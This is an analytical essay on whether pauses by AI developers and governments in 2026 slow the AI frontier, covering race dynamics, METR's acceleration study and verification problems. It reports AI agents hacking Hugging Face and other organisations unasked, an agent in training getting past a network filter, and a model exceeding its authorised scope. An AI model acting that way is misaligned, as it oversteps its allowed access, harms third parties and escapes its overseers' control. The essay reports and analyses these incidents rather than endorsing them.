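Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening. In February it had refused to obey the government, which punished it but did not get the contract it wanted. One reason for the difference is that a government can stop a company with a ban, but compelling it to supply good AI requires the company's continuing effort. Officials could have ignored the limits on the models they already had, since Anthropic could not detect a breach. But they also needed new models and engineers willing to support them. The Defense Production Act might have let the government force Anthropic to provide these, but the government never tested this.

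In the February dispute, the Pentagon had the advantage that it could use other companies' products instead of Anthropic's. The government's order in June was less effective because people who lost access to Fable could switch to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's older models. A ban on one developer's model does little to keep a capability from the public if another developer already sells something similar.

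The government can get around this problem by restraining several developers at once. During the same weeks, it asked OpenAI to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, although it had not received an order like the one Anthropic received. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

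Under the simple pause formula, a halt by one American company can delay the frontier by at most that company's lead over the next developer, which is usually another American company close behind. If the US government halted all American companies, the nearest rival would be Chinese and probably months behind, so a halt of two and a half weeks would delay the frontier by the full two and a half weeks.

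The measures of June 2026 restricted access to new models but let the companies keep developing them, although Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Fable or Mythos in their own work. The measures probably delayed public access by a couple of weeks and development by less.

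## AI developers that sped up or slowed the race

The American order of June 2026 kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for less than three weeks. AI developers have changed one another's plans for much longer, usually by pushing everyone to move faster.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but not released to the public, partly because its executives thought mistakes would harm Google's reputation more than a smaller company's. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". The company announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Microsoft invested billions more dollars in OpenAI in January and added a chatbot to its search engine on 7 February. Meta set up a generative AI group later that month, and Baidu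 presented a Chinese rival in March.

The best evidence of ChatGPT's influence is that Google, which had the technology and had decided not to release it, reversed that decision within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had no such effect on the next frontier model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it because it wanted to avoid starting a race. If Claude was ready in August, this restraint kept such chatbots from the public for about three months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. That estimate may overstate the effect of Anthropic's restraint. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and Anthropic's private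 decision could not ease that fear. A popular chatbot would probably have appeared within a year or so without OpenAI, since at least two other companies had similar products.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had promised it for around that date before R1 appeared. Other decisions are easier to trace to R1. In February OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning, which R1 displayed in full, and Baidu said it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next model. OpenAI published weights of its own that August.

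R1 seemed to show that a good model needed less computing power than investors had assumed, yet the large companies did not cut their spending. On 4 February, Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans to invest $75 billion that year, and later that month Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years. R1 therefore had a clearer effect on the direction of the race, towards open and cheaper models, than on its pace.

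By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important tests, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had declared his own code red. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI postponed advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, temporarily moved staff and held daily calls about improving ChatGPT. Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had not needed a code red because it sold mainly to businesses. A rival's success seems to hurry companies that might lose customers to it. It may also shift their effort from research to products, which speeds up competition without necessarily advancing the state of the art.

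### Who is ahead, and for how long

GPT-4 led for about a year. Some version of it ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024.

The lead now changes much faster. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and says it ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

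Rankings like these have a weakness, because a company that releases models often will reach first place often, even if its research is no faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes one way to reduce a similar distortion: the researchers draw a line between successive record scores, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Rankings also omit the models that companies use only internally. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

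Those three models appear in the most detailed outside study of a frontier developer so far. Staff of METR, which tests AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

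The estimate rests largely on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the change. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old rate without help from AI, rather than twice.

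Anthropic's researchers still directed the work, and AI mostly assisted them. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, twice what they had reported with an earlier model, Mythos 5. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress unless staff spend most of their research time on things the model doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments, or overrate their own gains. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

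It is less clear whether Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. The gap might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. METR did not study the other companies from the inside, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that Google was also seeing early signs of AI speeding up its own development.

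If METR's main estimate is right, a six-week pause at the frontier now gives up about as much progress as a three-month pause would have in 2024 or early 2025, but it still delays later advances by only six weeks.

### Early restraint and a withdrawn pledge

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University published a replica that August, so a comparable model was public three months before OpenAI released the full version in November.

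In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. OpenAI published a similar framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, although METR had also been promoting such policies. Anthropic apparently never stopped a frontier training run because of the pledge.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

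That condition follows the logic of the simple pause formula, since a company only one month ahead would give up first place to gain a one-month delay. But the change also made the commitment much weaker, because Anthropic would judge for itself whether its lead was significant, and a company in a close race can nearly always decide that it is not. No rival visibly sped up in response. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

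### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic began using Mythos internally in late February 2026, gave it to selected defenders in April, and released Fable 5, the limited version, in June. General users therefore got the model about three and a half months after Anthropic began using it.

Limiting access to Mythos gave defenders a head start, but it did not slow development at Anthropic, whose own researchers could use the model throughout. It may even have widened the company's lead, since rivals could neither buy the model nor train on its outputs. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing models, and its GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June. OpenAI adopted a similar practice in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra but reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Astra's abilities were worrying enough to explain that decision on their own, though Anthropic's example made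 it easier to defend commercially.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, working on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to attack it. In August OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

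OpenAI began a second pause on 25 September, five days after an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would halt all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Three days later, news broke that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

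The closest thing to a matched slowdown came in August, when Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had disclosed on 30 July that its models broke into three organisations during tests. Meta and Google later reported that their models had also hacked other companies, and Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The companies' similar failures explain their caution at least as well as imitation does.

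None of OpenAI's competitors stopped releasing new models because OpenAI had paused. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1. Google then released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It could have trained them long before the pause, so the releases don't prove that it sped up in response. But customers who wanted a new frontier model could get one from another company.

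### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

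He thought earlier calls for a pause, such as a 2023 open letter, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something to study. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

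His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

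Anthropic immediately and unconditionally committed to the evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Nevertheless, on 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that provides for outside auditors.

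Anthropic itself did not immediately slow down. It launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and one of the three internal models that METR examined finished training in September or October.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

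Anthropic used the delay to move staff from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved and more than a hundred other employees were following. The company also moved sensitive models to isolated computers to make them harder to steal. But smaller research experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for part of the delay.

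Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It set a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is apt because the wait sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. If AI could one day design and train its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, but a 90-day wait would allow only four. The wait matters less now because people can keep using the previous model. But Anthropic finished its last three internal models only one or two months apart, so with a 90-day wait its researchers would usually be working with a model that at least one newer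 model had already surpassed.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal concerned future systems, and they did not announce a matching delay to OpenAI's training. Google's autumn releases could not have been a response to Amodei's announcement because they came before it. They are better evidence of how little Google changed its releases after Hassabis endorsed the September essay.

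### Promises spread faster than slowdowns

| Restraint | Similar promises by rivals | Slowdowns by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks | None known |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | None known, though OpenAI later restricted Astra's cyber capabilities | None known |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Support for pacing in general | Partial pauses at Anthropic, after its own incidents |
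| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI made the same commitment | None attributable to it |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | None announced in the first days |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks safe practices spread. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also pushes the whole field to go faster.

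Most of the evidence for this mechanism is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, but it would explain the pattern in the table. A rival that copies a popular safety practice becomes more attractive to staff and customers. If it copies a delay, it loses sales and perhaps its place in the race, while everyone shares any safety benefit. The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so drawing rivals into both races at once is not worth it. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

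A company may do less than it promised, even when a rival has made the same promise. The same critic calls the evaluator commitment excellent but says neither company has given outsiders the full access an employee has, largely because both have trade secrets to protect.

### What a lone pause can achieve

How much Anthropic's six-week delay slows the frontier depends on its lead over the next developer's internal models, which outsiders don't know. If the lead is three months, the frontier arrives up to six weeks late. If the lead is one month, the frontier arrives a month late and Anthropic ends up two weeks behind the new leader. Research that continued during the delay would reduce the slowdown in either case. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that he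 said researchers could use.

Supporters of acting alone point to other effects, including the signal a pause sends. They argue that a company that gives up money to slow down shows that it believes its own warnings, and rivals or politicians may then take them more seriously. Warnings alone can't show this, because a company that only wanted publicity would issue the same ones. It is unclear how much the signal cost Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect much harm, though the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them.

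Rivals also have to see a signal in time to respond to it. Claude's postponement in 2022 could not reassure OpenAI because OpenAI did not know about it, and rivals learned of the 2026 delay only at the end of the month in which pretraining should have begun. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing, a leader that slows down can get its rival to slow down too only if the rival sees the leader's slowdown.

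AI developers may also influence governments. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The White House Accord came 17 days after his September essay and included a version of the first step he proposed there. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Washington, and several companies were asking for rules, so how much Amodei contributed is uncertain. The Accord has no legal force, and in his November essay Amodei asks Congress for more: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and power to block models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards.

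A pause can also deprive followers of something to copy. Anthropic's halt to general releases does this sooner than its training delay, which keeps nothing from rivals until the date the new model would have come out. But one company can achieve little alone, because a Chinese laboratory that cannot train on Anthropic's newest model can train on Google's, and Google released four models during the autumn. This argument for pausing is much stronger when all the American developers hold back together.

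### If the United States slowed down together

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if all the leading American laboratories slowed. It considered one policy that limits what companies may use to develop AI and another that makes them hold finished models longer before release. Its analysis of both starts from estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not benefit from American work.

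In the first scenario, the government limits the computing power used to build new models, or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large cut in computing power reduces the lead less than one might expect.

The formula behind the 13-month estimate adds 3.25 months to the lead for each doubling of the computing advantage. If American laboratories used only half of their computing power on new models, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, and their lead without drafting would fall to just under ten months. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation would leave a little over three. If they used only a quarter, the only lead left would be perhaps two months from models that American companies have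 not released. The true loss would probably be smaller, because a follower gains less from copying as it gets closer. Still, the conclusion that the United States would keep its lead depends on the limit being moderate.

In the second scenario, American companies develop models at the same speed but hold each new one for an extra six months of safety tests. If copying American models saves Chinese laboratories about six months, the delay sets them back roughly as much as it does the American public. The best Chinese models then stay about as far behind the best American models on sale, but fall further behind the unreleased ones. If Chinese laboratories turned out not to need American models at all, they would come within about a month of what Americans could buy, although the gap to the best internal models would stay the same.

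Delaying a model's release does little to slow followers who couldn't copy it anyway, so the effect of a delay depends largely on how well American companies already prevent copying. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1% after it added defences. But Chinese customers can still use Claude through grey-market resellers, some of which also sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

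Programming skill is especially hard to protect from copying. When a model works on a customer's computer, the customer can see which files it changes and which tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can run the code and train on what works. MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of work, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the first copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed. Delaying a release would also keep these examples from followers, which matters because programming skill helps AI build better AI.

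ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching a deal with China. But if developers held models back longer before release, the public would know less about the strongest ones, which the developers could keep using for research.

### Who checks a delay, and who gains from one

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has slowed down. Only Anthropic knew when it had intended to start pretraining, and any laboratory could describe an ordinary technical delay as a safety measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that checking is difficult even when a company cooperates. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and the report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Midway through the study, Anthropic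 also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which evaluators would need to know to tell whether a delay had really moved effort to safety.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its private estimates. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The difference is small, but METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

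Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The details that would let outsiders verify a slowdown could also help followers catch up. Letting evaluators see everything but publish only a verdict partly solves this problem, though the public then has to trust their judgement and independence. One member of METR's team was offered a job by Anthropic during the work and turned it down, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

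thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress obtain the unredacted report by subpoena. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without publishing it to competitors.

The other common objection is that slowing down together protects the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but opposes letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the leading company. Trent describes pacing as a "moat". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only the largest laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules would require, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He adds that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but does not address how to control the officials who would have the power to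 shut it down.

How much rules on the pace of AI development would protect incumbents depends on their design. A limit that applies only at the frontier would let smaller companies go at full speed until they caught up with the leaders, but would then stop them from passing. Licensing and testing costs that fall on everyone would be worse for newcomers. A private agreement among the leading companies would raise the most suspicion, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei himself says some forms of coordination would need government support.

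Amodei argues that nobody should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves, and that any federal law should let states pass stricter ones and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for these terms. Anthropic would still benefit from a limit that held every developer to the same pace while it was ahead, so its proposals are easier to trust when it gives up some of its lead first.
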